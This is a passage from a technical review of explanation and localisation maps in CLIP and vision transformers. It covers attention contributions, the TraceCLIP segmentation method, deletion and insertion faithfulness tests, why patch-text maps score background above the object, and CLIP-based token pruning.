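The patch contributions score highest on both measures. With ViT-B/16, they place the best-matching patch inside the box more than three times as often as the final patch outputs do. Adding the residual accounts for most of the drop from the contributions to the final outputs, and the feed-forward layer then lowers region accuracy from 15.1% to 11.3%. Region accuracy is still only 10.6% when every patch gets the same average feed-forward output, so differences between patches in that layer's output aren't the main cause of this second drop.

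In ViT-B/16, region accuracy is lower for contributions from earlier blocks, falling to 37.0%, 25.5% and 7.9% for the second, third and fourth blocks from the end. In ViT-L/14, the fourth block from the end still reaches 35.8%, which suggests that the larger model builds its image vector over more blocks.

The region test suits the contributions particularly well. Their average over a box points in the same direction as their sum, which is the box's share of the class token's attention update. CLIP's training shaped the whole update to match captions, so the test checks whether part of it still matches the right word. The attention weights also determine how much each patch counts in the average, so patches with very low weights hardly affect it.

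The region test uses cosines, which ignore a vector's length. If the pointing test does too, a patch with a tiny contribution can still rank first, like the tail in the example. With one attention head, the weight would only scale the patch's value, so the contribution and the value would have the same cosine with any text. With twelve heads, the weights determine how much each head's slice counts. A contribution combines the slices in the proportions CLIP used, whereas the value-only readout weights them equally.

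### From contributions to a segmentation

Used directly for segmentation, the last block's contributions average only 25.6 mIoU with ViT-B/16 over the five benchmarks without a background class. The final patch outputs average 11.9. TraceCLIP therefore uses the contributions to control how patches share information. The method has four steps:

1. Give each patch the class that its contribution matches best, with a confidence $P_i$ between 0 and 1.
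2. Connect neighbouring patches on the grid. A step between patches with the same label costs 1, and a step between different labels costs $1 + \min(P_i, P_j)$.
3. Find the cheapest path between every pair of patches. With $D_{ij}$ as its cost, compute a gate $G_{ij}$ proportional to $\exp(-D_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)$.
4. Multiply ordinary query-query attention weights by $G_{ij}^{1.5}$, rescale them to sum to one, and use them to average the value vectors.

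The averaged values pass through the output projection, the final normalisation and $W_{\text{proj}}$. Like ClearCLIP, the method leaves out the last residual connection and feed-forward layer.

If two neighbouring patches have different labels with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, a step between them counts as 1.6 instead of 1. Patches on opposite sides of a boundary between confidently labelled regions therefore exchange less information, even when their query vectors are similar.

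TraceCLIP averages 39.8 mIoU on the five benchmarks without a background class, compared with 38.2 for NACLIP and 37.5 for ClearCLIP. On the three benchmarks with a background class, TraceCLIP averages 42.7 and NACLIP 41.4. TraceCLIP's gain over ClearCLIP is larger with ViT-L/14, where it averages 39.0 and ClearCLIP 34.5 on the benchmarks without a background class.

In the ablation, query-query attention alone scores 37.5 and the gate alone scores 30.1. Adding the gate to query-query attention gains 2.3 points, but some of this gain may come from favouring nearby patches rather than from the contributions. Within a region that has a single label, $D_{ij}$ is the number of grid steps, so the gate favours nearby patches much as NACLIP does. On Cityscapes, TraceCLIP scores seven points higher than ClearCLIP but only 1.5 points higher than NACLIP. Setting the boundary penalty to zero would separate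 the two effects, but the ablation doesn't include this variant.

### Conflicting results for the value vectors

In the COCO tests, the last block's value vectors have a region accuracy of 8.4%, compared with 43.1% for the contributions. Yet in the segmentation ablation, reading the values directly averages 26.3 mIoU over five benchmarks, compared with 25.6 for the contributions. The measures differ, but segmentation also needs the right class for each patch, often from a longer list, so features that are so poor at naming the object in a box shouldn't match the contributions at segmentation.

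The two experiments probably process the values differently. For the COCO test, Liu and colleagues describe merging the values across heads and projecting them into the shared space, but don't mention the output projection $W_o$. For the ablation, they say all variants use the same inference pipeline, which includes $W_o$ and the final normalisation.

The code would still run without error if $W_o$ were left out, because in ViT-B/16 the twelve slices of 64 numbers join into a vector of 768, the input length of $W_{\text{proj}}$. But $W_{\text{proj}}$ is meant for vectors in token coordinates, and $W_o$ maps the joined slices into those coordinates. Without it, the resulting vectors would be largely unrelated to the texts. In the COCO test, the values matched the target class no better inside the object's box than outside it, as we would expect from such vectors.

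Liu and colleagues take the gap between values and contributions as a sign that the class token's attention selects the patch content that matches language best. If the value test did omit $W_o$, this comparison can't support that conclusion. Comparing the contributions with the attention output, which includes $W_o$, is fairer. On COCO with ViT-B/16, the contributions still lead by about seven points in region accuracy and 17 in pointing accuracy, which is smaller than their lead over the values.

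### Localisation and faithful explanation

A map that highlights the named object localises well, but it is a faithful explanation only if it highlights what the model's score depended on. If CLIP recognises a waterbird partly from the water around it, a faithful map should include some of the water, but that would lower its mIoU.

Li and colleagues present CLIP Surgery as a way to explain the original CLIP, and argue that methods with extra layers or fine-tuning don't do this. CLIP Surgery keeps the original weights, but the parallel path that produces its map doesn't feed into the image-level score. Replacing that path's attention weights with random numbers would ruin the map but leave the score unchanged. The maps are therefore good evidence that the frozen network contains information about where objects are, but they don't show how CLIP arrived at its score. The mIoU and mSC results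 can't show this either, because both compare the map with human annotations.

A deletion test checks the map against the model's behaviour by removing pixels in order of map score, highest first, and recording how quickly the model's accuracy falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order. If the map is faithful, average accuracy should be low during deletion and high during insertion.

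### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, raise a similar objection to MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery, namely that the features these methods highlight may play no part in the prediction. Their own method starts from the gradient of the image-text score $S$ with respect to the class token's attention output $o$, before the output projection. The map is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big),$$

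where $c$ runs over channels. If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight $a_{0i}$, and the attention output affected the score only through a linear projection, the expression inside the brackets would be exactly the patch's contribution to the score. The actual gradient also includes the route through the last feed-forward layer.

Zhao and colleagues found the softmax weights too sparse for a useful map, so they replaced them with the similarity between the class token's query and each key, rescaled from 0 to 1. They also computed the last attention layer with one head instead of twelve.

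The deletion and insertion tests used ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and changed 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, averaged over the steps, using maps for the correct class name. The last two columns measure localisation on 12,419 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. Average precision depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, while mask IoU also depends on the scale of the map's values.

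| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Average precision | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token's attention | 38.3 | 24.9 | −13.4 | 28.8 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.2 | 26.8 | −7.4 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.5 | 33.4 | 4.9 | 45.6 | 24.8 |
| CLIP Surgery | 31.2 | 38.3 | 7.0 | 46.1 | 34.7 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 24.6 | 38.4 | 13.7 | 56.6 | 28.7 |

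Grad-CAM is an older gradient method designed for convolutional networks. Grad-ECLIP has the best deletion score and nearly ties with CLIP Surgery on insertion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly equal scores to the whole object, so the first pixels deleted are often not the ones that matter most.

CLIP Surgery has the highest mask IoU, but its insertion score exceeds its deletion score by only about half as much as Grad-ECLIP's does. However, ranking the five maps by average precision gives the same order as ranking them by this difference. For all eight methods that Zhao and colleagues compared, the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. On ImageNet, then, the maps that rank an object's pixels best also tend to be the most faithful, perhaps because the class name usually describes the main object.

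The agreement weakens when the text is a full caption. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on COCO, measuring how often the model matched a caption with the right picture. The difference between insertion and deletion was 3.3 points for Grad-ECLIP and 1.0 for MaskCLIP, but −3.7 for CLIP Surgery. So although CLIP Surgery's maps had the best outlines on ImageNet, they were poor at identifying the image regions CLIP relied on to match these captions.

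### Whether Grad-ECLIP explains CLIP

Grad-ECLIP also changes the forward pass, so the criticism of CLIP Surgery applies to it. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) test how much the single head changes CLIP's output, using two pictures, each with its own text. On CLIP's usual scale of 100 times the cosine, the matching pairs scored 29.1 and 35.1 with the original attention. With a single head, they scored 17.6 and 17.5, and the second picture now matched the first picture's text better, at 22.5. Cui and Fan argue that an explanation of this weaker model can't also explain CLIP.

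They also prove that the sum over channels in Grad-ECLIP's formula is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{0i}} = \sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}.$$

This gradient shows how much the score would rise if the class token attended more to patch $i$. In the earlier example, it is 0.95 for the tail and 0.90 for the head, although the tail contributed almost nothing. The real attention weights would correct for this, but Grad-ECLIP's replacement weights do so less reliably. Grad-ECLIP scales queries and keys to length 1, which can reverse the ranking of the keys. In Cui and Fan's example, the query is $(1, 0)$ and the keys are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.414, 1.414)$. The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, but the cosines are 0.8 and 0.71.

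Zhao and colleagues report that maps from the original twelve heads highlight some of the surroundings, while the map from a single head concentrates on the named object. If the surroundings affect the model's actual score, the single-head map omits part of the explanation.

The deletion results still count in Grad-ECLIP's favour. The tests presumably measured accuracy with the ordinary twelve-head CLIP, and removing the pixels that Grad-ECLIP highlighted reduced that accuracy fastest. Cui and Fan's objection refutes the claim that Grad-ECLIP describes CLIP's computation, but its maps can still be useful for predicting which pixels CLIP needs.

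Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a picture. They guessed correctly 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them. This is weak evidence because each person judged only five pictures per condition. They also always saw the pictures without maps first, so practice may have helped. The reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.066.

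### LeGrad and the effect of a threshold

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights as the map itself. At each layer, it averages the output tokens, measures the average's similarity to the text, and computes the gradient of that similarity. It then discards negative gradients, averages over heads and query tokens, and sums the layers. LeGrad leaves the forward pass unchanged, but it differentiates a score based on the average of all tokens, and CLIP doesn't use that average for its own score.

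The table below compares LeGrad with the contribution maps of Gandelsman and colleagues on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. Both deletion rows show ImageNet accuracy in percent, averaged over deletions of up to 90% of the pixels.

| Measure | Contributions | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Deletion, least relevant pixels first (higher is better) | 52.8 | 52.3 |
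| Mean average precision, ImageNet-Segmentation | 81.4 | 82.5 |
| mIoU, ImageNet-Segmentation | 40.3 | 58.7 |
| mIoU, OpenImages V7 points | 9.4 | 48.4 |

Grad-CAM, the older method, scores 22.9 and 45.3 in the two deletion tests, clearly worse than both newer methods. The newer two are almost equally faithful by this measure, but LeGrad's mIoU on OpenImages is five times the other's.

The threshold may explain much of the apparently sharp split between faithfulness and localisation. Bousselham and colleagues count every pixel above 0.5 on a map as part of the object. If a few patches have very large contributions, most of the object can fall below 0.5 even when its pixels rank above the background. Deletion tests and average precision use only the ranking, and the two methods nearly tie on both. Gandelsman and colleagues' own results on ImageNet-Segmentation fit this account. They report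 a mean average precision of 81.6, practically the same as in the LeGrad comparison, but an mIoU 14 points higher.

### What a drop in the score can miss

Deletion tests depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Grey or random patches make a picture unlike the photographs CLIP learned from, which may lower accuracy even if the removed content was unimportant. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that, for a model that classifies breast MRI scans, the order of the two best explanation methods changed with the replacement. It ultimately uses attention masking, which prevents the model from attending to removed patches and so needs no replacement pixels. Its models and pictures are very different from CLIP's, but small gaps, such as the two points between MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery on ImageNet, may also change with the replacement.

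A fall in one class's score also doesn't show that a region is specific to that class. Suppose masking a patch of water lowers the score for "duck" by 3 points and the score for "boat" by 5. The water supports both classes, but "boat" more strongly. *Beyond Mean Foils* (2026) tests for specificity in a method that divides a picture into eight regions and selects the one whose removal most reduces the target class's score. It compares the target's drop with the largest drop among competing classes, because the target's drop can exceed their average and still be smaller than the drop for one of them.

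## Maps that score the background above the object

In the unmodified patch-text map of a CLIP model, the patches that best match an object's name usually lie outside the object. A loss of spatial information wouldn't explain this, because a map with no spatial information would score the object above the background in about half of all pictures. Li and colleagues measured a negative mSC for every unmodified CLIP encoder they tested, and they treat the higher background scores as a fault to correct. Schaffer and colleagues reply that nothing in CLIP's training encouraged higher scores for the object.

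### Comparing mean scores

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of patches on the object, $\mathcal{M}^c$ all other patches, and $S_i$ the score of patch $i$ for the object's own class. The two mean scores are

$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}} S_i, \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}^c|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}^c} S_i.$$

A map is aligned if $S_{\text{obj}}$ is clearly higher, inverted if $S_{\text{bg}}$ is clearly higher, and uninformative if the two are about equal. For a CLIP model, Schaffer and colleagues define $S_i$ as the cosine between the projected patch and the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For an ordinary classifier, they apply the classification head to the patch as if it were the class token and use the logit (the unnormalised score) of the correct class as $S_i$.

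For each model, they report $A$, the percentage of pictures in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ exceeds $S_{\text{bg}}$. They call a model aligned if $A$ is at least 66.7% and inverted if it is below 33.3%. Since $A$ depends only on which mean is larger, a value near 50% could come from flat maps or from strong maps that favour the object in some pictures and the background in others. $A$ also uses only the correct class's text, so it can't show whether the background scores high only for that class or for any text.

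On COCO, Liu and colleagues measured an average object-background separation of −0.042 for the final patch outputs of ViT-B/16 and −0.048 for those of ViT-L/14. These gaps are large for CLIP, because a cosine difference of 0.042 changes the odds in its training loss by a factor of about 67 when the multiplier is at its cap.

### A survey of pretrained models

Schaffer and colleagues computed $A$ on PartImageNet++, a collection of annotated ImageNet photographs, for 25 classifiers and 41 contrastive image-text models. They mainly used the patch outputs of the second-to-last block, because those of the last block usually receive no gradient. The table shows $A$ in percent for both blocks in some of the models.

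| Model | Type | Second-to-last block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | classifier | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| DeiT-B/16 | classifier | 92.2 | 95.1 |
| DeiT-S/16 | classifier | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | classifier | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | contrastive | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | contrastive | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/16 | contrastive | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/32 | contrastive | 22.5 | 14.6 |

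All 41 contrastive models are inverted. Of the classifiers, 19 are aligned, four are inverted and two fall in between. In both CLIP and an aligned classifier, the early blocks give uninformative maps. With depth, CLIP's maps increasingly favour the background, while the classifier's increasingly favour the object.

The inverted classifiers recognise pictures well. DeiT-S/16 classifies 90.6% of the test photographs correctly, almost as many as the aligned ViT-B/16 (91.2%). The larger DeiT-B/16 is aligned, so models from one family can differ in the direction of their maps. Two of the other inverted classifiers were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique for finding weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss.

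A classifier's logit depends on the patch vector's length as well as its direction, so long object vectors with negative logits could have produced a false inversion. Schaffer and colleagues ruled this out by repeating the measurement with cosines, which gave 1.3% for DeiT-S/16.

DINOv2-L/14, with a classification head trained on top, is one of the two in-between cases. Its overall $A$ at the last block is 63.5%, but its maps there are uninformative for animals and aligned for other objects. One block earlier, they are inverted for animals and uninformative for other objects. A single figure for a model can therefore be misleading about a particular class.

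Inversion can occur without the contrastive softmax, which is a plausible cause because it compares every picture with every caption in the batch. SigLIP instead uses a sigmoid loss that scores each image-caption pair separately. The published SigLIP encoders have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 that has one, on 400 million pairs for 32 epochs. This model is also inverted. At the second-to-last block, its $A$ is 22.5%, compared with 5.7% for an OpenCLIP model with the same image encoder, the same dataset and about the same amount of training. The sigmoid loss may weaken the effect, but a single training run isn't enough to establish this.

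More training doesn't remove the inversion either. Across 29 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, $A$ at the second-to-last block stays between 2.0% and 13.8%, and mostly falls with more data and longer training. For ViT-B/16, it falls from 13.8% in the smallest run to 2.2% in the largest. At the last block, which the usual patch-text map uses, the same two models score 16.5% and 15.2%, so scale makes little difference there.

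### An object patch in noise

In photographs, backgrounds carry information about objects. Ducks are more likely to appear near water, so a model could score water patches highly for "duck" because the two occur together. Schaffer and colleagues ruled this out by generating pictures in which the background is random noise, independent of the object.

Each picture has 20 by 20 pixels and contains one 8 by 8 object at a random position. For contrastive training, a hidden random vector $w$ produces both the object $x$ and a stand-in for its caption, $y$:

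$$x = \alpha_x w + \varepsilon_x, \qquad y = \alpha_y V w + \varepsilon_y.$$

The matrix $V$ keeps only 16 dimensions of $w$, and $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_y$ are independent noise. The image encoder is a small 12-layer vision transformer that divides the picture into a 10 by 10 grid. The experiment covers 81 settings with three random seeds each. Eleven of the 243 runs failed to converge, which leaves 232 contrastive models.

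Whether the map scores the object or the background higher depends most on the object-to-background noise ratio, which is roughly the standard deviation of the object's pixels divided by that of the background pixels. The table gives the most common outcome. The classifiers come from a matching experiment with 10 or 20 object classes.

| Ratio | Contrastive models | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | inverted | aligned |
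| Close to 1 | aligned | uninformative |
| Well above 1 (object varies more) | inverted | inverted |

Only the first row matches the pretrained models, where contrastive encoders are inverted and most classifiers are aligned. That isn't enough to conclude that real backgrounds vary more than real objects in the relevant sense, because photographs don't have a single ratio of background variation to object variation. The experiment establishes that the training objective alone doesn't determine the direction, since both kinds of model change direction with the data.

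The random seed also affects whether a model's maps are inverted. In a setting that usually gives aligned maps, one of three seeds gave an inverted model, and a setting that usually gives inverted maps also produced an aligned one. In one setting, the three seeds produced one model of each kind. Models trained on the same task reached similar performance, so the inverted ones aren't failed runs.

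The noise is independent of the object, so the inverted models can't be relying on backgrounds that tend to appear with it. Either attention has carried information about the object into the noise patches, or the embeddings of the object's own patches point away from the embedding of the matching text.

### The same classifier with opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a network can classify optimally and still produce any of the three kinds of map. Their toy image is a row of $N$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_N$. One randomly chosen position holds the object. If the object belongs to class $i$, its value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. All other positions hold background values with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

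Define the evidence for class $i$ at position $n$ as

$$E_{i,n} = e^{(\delta_n^2 - \delta_{i,n}^2)/2}, \qquad \delta_n = z_n/\sigma, \qquad \delta_{i,n} = (z_n - \mu_i)/\sigma_i.$$

Here $\delta_n$ and $\delta_{i,n}$ measure how many standard deviations $z_n$ lies from the background's mean and from the class's mean. Up to a constant factor, $E_{i,n}$ is how many times more likely the value $z_n$ is under class $i$ than under the background. Since the object could be anywhere, the optimal classifier sums $E_{i,n}$ over all positions to get $v_i = \sum_n E_{i,n}$. Its logit for class $i$ is $\log v_i + \beta_i$, where $\beta_i = \log\pi_i - \log\sigma_i$ and $\pi_i$ is the frequency of the class.

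One attention block is enough to compute this. With $K$ classes, the tokens are

$$x_n = (1, E_{1,n}, \dots, E_{K,n}), \qquad x_{\text{cls}} = (1, 0, \dots, 0).$$

The queries and keys use only the first entry, which is 1 for every token, so each token attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens. The value matrix is $W_V = (N+1)\,\alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $N+1$ cancels the averaging, and attention therefore adds $\alpha$ times the sum of all tokens to each token. After the residual connection, the entry for class $i$ is

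$$\text{class token: } \alpha v_i, \qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } E_{i,n} + \alpha v_i.$$

The classification head divides each class entry by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. This gives

$$\text{class-token logit} = \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad S_{i,n} = \log\!\left(v_i + \frac{E_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i.$$

The class token's logit doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so every permitted $\alpha$ gives the same optimal predictions and the same loss. The patch scores do depend on $\alpha$, because the residual connection carries each patch's own evidence without the factor $\alpha$. More evidence raises a patch's score if $\alpha$ is positive and lowers it if $\alpha$ is $-1$ or less. Values between $-1$ and 0 are excluded because they could require the logarithm of a negative number for some patches.

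Suppose there is one class with mean 2, all standard deviations are 1, and a picture has one object value, 2, and two background values, 1 and 0. The evidence $e^{2z-2}$ is then 7.39, 1 and 0.14, with a sum of 8.52. Without $\beta_i$, the scores are as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object (2) | Background (1) | Background (0) | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 | 2.77 | 2.25 | 2.16 | aligned |
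| −1 | 2.14 | 0.13 | 2.02 | 2.13 | inverted |
| −10 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 2.13 | 2.14 | weakly inverted |
| 100 | 2.14 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 2.14 | nearly uninformative |

By the theorem, if the class and background distributions differ, the expected difference $S_{\text{obj}} - S_{\text{bg}}$ is positive for every $\alpha > 0$ and negative for every $\alpha \leq -1$. As $|\alpha|$ grows, the difference goes to zero in every picture. The result about its sign holds only on average because a background value can resemble the class more than the object's value does. The proof is a comparison of each pair of object and background values with the same pair swapped. The ordering that gives the object stronger evidence is always more probable, so the sign of $\alpha$ determines the sign of the average difference.

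The result also does not depend on the unusual logarithm in the head. Without it, the head is linear, as in a real classifier. The network then no longer outputs the exact probabilities, but the predicted class and the order of the patches stay the same.

In the toy network, the value-only readout gives an aligned map even when the final patch outputs give an inverted one. The value of patch $n$ has the class entry $(N+1)\,\alpha E_{i,n}$, and dividing by $\alpha$ leaves a score that rises with the evidence whatever the sign of $\alpha$. The inversion arises when the network adds a residual of one sign to an attention output of the opposite sign. Lan and colleagues' finding that the last residual degrades CLIP's maps is compatible with this mechanism, though they attribute the damage to a few dominant channels.

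The theorem covers only one-dimensional pictures with a single object and a single attention block with uniform weights, and it needs an embedding with more dimensions than there are classes. It concerns patch outputs that don't enter the loss, whereas real CLIP models are inverted even at the second-to-last block, whose outputs do receive a gradient. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't explain which kind of map a real model ends up with. If the direction were arbitrary in practice, 41 contrastive models wouldn't all be inverted, so something in their training or data must favour inversion.

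### Attention between unrelated regions

Li and colleagues attribute the inversion to query-key attention that links regions with different meanings. Object patches then take in values from the background, and background patches from the object, which reverses the map.

CLIP lacked local supervision, as they point out, but their evidence that attention crosses between object and background is ambiguous. They found that the highest-scoring patch gives only a small share of its attention to the object, but in an inverted map that patch tends to lie on the background. If they selected it from the unmodified map, the small share could mean that a background patch was attending to other background patches, as expected if attention is consistent. Measuring attention from patches known to be on the object would avoid this ambiguity.

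In the survey, the background already scores above the object in 98% of pictures before the last block of CLIP's ViT-B/16, and in about 86% after it. The inversion therefore can't start in the last block's attention, although it might start in the attention of earlier blocks. Switching the last block to value-value attention makes mSC positive, but this shows only that the values contain the right information.

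The same group had earlier attributed the inversion to pooling. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) called it "semantic shift" and replaced attention pooling with max pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each channel. Their model, ECLIP, has a positive mSC of 28.8 on Pascal VOC with ViT-B/16. Because ECLIP also needs further training, this result doesn't show that pooling caused the inversion. The attention and pooling explanations are most plausible for CLIP's ResNets, which also produce inverted maps and use attention only in their final pooling layer.

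### Weaker gradients to object patches

A different explanation comes from Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*. In their approximation, the gradient that reaches a patch through the class token is proportional to the attention the class token gives that patch:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \cos(u, t)}\cdot\frac{\partial \cos(u, t)}{\partial u}\cdot a_{0j},$$

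with $u$ the image embedding, $t$ the text embedding and $a_{0j}$ the attention weight. Patches that receive much attention come to resemble the text. If object patches receive little, they stay less similar to it and keep more local detail.

To test this, Lee and Choi ranked the 576 patches of ViT-L/14 on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each describe one object in a picture. Patches on the described object ranked near the bottom in similarity to the class token, and even lower in similarity to the text. Zhao and colleagues localised objects poorly using the class token's raw attention, which also fits the idea that attention often falls outside the object.

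These results confirm the inversion but don't show that gradients cause it. Training updates weight matrices that all patches share, and content that is background in one picture may be the object in another, so a small gradient for one patch in one picture doesn't leave that patch undertrained. Weak training alone would also make the object's score unpredictable. For the object to score reliably below the background, something must also raise the background patches' scores or lower the object patches' scores. The approximation also concerns the value vectors, yet maps read directly from the values are much better than maps read from the final outputs.

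Lee and Choi suggest that the text encoder makes the inversion worse. The token whose final state becomes the text embedding gives 68% of its last-layer attention to the start-of-sentence marker and only 14% to the words that describe the object. But inversion doesn't require a text encoder, since DeiT-S/16 is inverted and has none. The same text embeddings also produce aligned maps when a method changes only the image readout.

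### Object information in background patches

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that background patches score high because they contain information about the object. Image-level labels don't specify where the object is, most patches show background, and global attention lets any patch receive information from any other. The network can then lower its loss by spreading the object's meaning over the background patches and collecting it from there, a behaviour they call lazy aggregation.

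In the main test, they masked patches of the input picture for a ViT-B/16 classifier. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. Masking the least similar 70% instead cut accuracy by as much as 60%. The classifier therefore doesn't need the pixels under the most similar patches, so the features there must resemble the class token for some reason other than their own pixels. Information could have spread to them from the object, or the class token and the background patches could share a component in every picture. The masking test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

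Limiting attention gives more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the object's box. In a small vision transformer, this rose from 50.1% with ordinary attention to 59.8% when every layer could attend only within small windows, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Spreading information across the picture therefore seems to help recognition, although the windowed network may differ in other ways too.

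Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the share of background patches by about 10%. The top patch then lay inside the box in 52% of pictures, up from 44%, but accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%. Register tokens, extra tokens that give the network somewhere to store global information, didn't help.

In the synthetic contrastive models, noise patches can score above the object even though the noise contains no information about it, which is consistent with spreading. In the toy network with $\alpha = -1$, attention writes the total evidence into every patch, and the residual then cancels the object's own share at the object's position. Spreading alone would give all patches equal scores, but the cancellation lowers the object's score below the background's.

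### Why two studies disagree about classifiers

Shi and colleagues conclude that ordinary vision transformer classifiers favour the background, with the top patch inside the object's box in only 42.7% of pictures. In the survey, a ViT-B/16 classifier has an $A$ of 98.4%. Different training runs and pictures may explain part of the difference, but "patch score" also has a different meaning in each study.

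Shi and colleagues compare each patch with the picture's class token, which may encode the setting and other general properties of the picture along with the object. Schaffer and colleagues compare each patch with the classifier's weights for the correct class. Suppose a feature vector has two components, one for the class and one for the scene as a whole, and the class token is $(1, 2)$.

| Patch | Vector | Score for the class | Cosine with the class token |
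|---|---|---|---|
| Object | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.65 |
| Background | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

The object scores higher than the background on the class score, but lower on similarity to the class token. Both columns come from the same network.

The summaries also differ in their sensitivity to outliers. One extreme background patch can decide whether the top patch lies in a box but hardly affect $A$, which depends on averages over many patches. Both findings about classifiers can therefore be correct.

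Lee and Choi found that object patches in CLIP rank low both in class score and in similarity to the class token. In most classifiers, they rank low only in similarity to the class token. The spreading described by lazy aggregation may occur in both kinds of model, but another factor must explain why class scores are aligned with the object in most classifiers and inverted in CLIP.

### Using the negated map

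If the background reliably scores higher, reversing the sign of the map should help find the object. Li and colleagues' earlier work included this as a baseline called RCLIP. On Pascal VOC with ViT-B/16, it reaches 37.4 mIoU, about halfway between the scores of the unmodified map and CLIP Surgery. An inverted map therefore contains information about the object's location, though a better readout recovers more.

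Negating the scores works for one phrase at a time, but it can't repair a segmentation, because the class that matches worst would then win. A dog patch that scores 0.20 for "dog" and 0.12 for "car" would be labelled "car".

Large vision-language models offer a practical use. Models such as LLaVA pass CLIP's patch vectors to a language model as visual tokens, and discarding most of these tokens saves computation. Oh and Kim (2026), in *AnchorPrune*, decide which tokens to protect using the negated similarity

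$$s_i = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_i^\top t_m,$$

where $v_i$ is the normalised patch vector and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ are the embeddings of the question, split into segments if it is too long for the text encoder. The highest-scoring tokens fill at most half the budget. The rest goes to tokens that receive much attention from the class token and differ from those already chosen. With 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, the method keeps 93.9% of the full model's average performance.

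Oh and Kim also ran the same method without negating the similarity. MME tests general perception and reasoning, POPE tests whether a model can tell if objects are present, and TextVQA requires reading text in pictures.

| Tokens kept | Similarity | MME | POPE | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | none needed | 1509.1 | 85.8 | 58.3 |
| 64 | ordinary | 1355.8 | 80.2 | 56.0 |
| 64 | negated | 1420.2 | 85.8 | 56.1 |
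| 32 | ordinary | 1245.4 | 74.2 | 53.7 |
| 32 | negated | 1394.7 | 85.3 | 54.2 |

Negation helps a great deal on MME and POPE but very little on TextVQA. The ordinary direction is therefore worse than the negated one, but this comparison doesn't show how good the negated direction is in absolute terms.

An ablation by Lee and Choi supplies the missing random baseline. Their pruning method, LiteLVLM, also keeps low-similarity tokens, and they tested it on a model that outlines the object a phrase describes. Averaged over four token budgets on RefCOCO, keeping the most similar tokens scored 52.7, keeping random tokens 65.0 and keeping the least similar tokens 66.1. High similarity is therefore a strong sign that a token is unhelpful for this task, but choosing tokens for their low similarity is barely better than choosing at random. Random tokens are hard to beat partly because they cover the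 whole picture. Adding tokens that contribute strongly to the class token raised the score to 68.9.

Oh and Kim use the sign change as an empirical signal for the CLIP-based models they tested and don't claim that CLIP's similarities are always inverted. For Qwen2.5-VL, which lacks a paired CLIP text encoder, they compare visual tokens with the language model's word embeddings and leave the sign positive.

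### Whether inversion is a defect

There is little reason to call inversion a defect for the task CLIP was trained on. The loss doesn't penalise it, inverted classifiers can be about as accurate as aligned ones, and the OpenCLIP models with the most training are no less inverted than the others. The window-attention experiment even suggests that some mixing of object and background information helps recognition.

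The inverted map is misleading when used as a heat map for localisation. The inversion comes mostly from treating a patch output as if it were an image embedding, since other readouts from the same frozen weights score the object higher. Training also has some effect on how useful the patches are. Shi and colleagues changed how the class token collects information during pretraining and report better results on 12 benchmarks, including segmentation and object discovery. A model intended for such tasks could reasonably be trained to avoid inversion.

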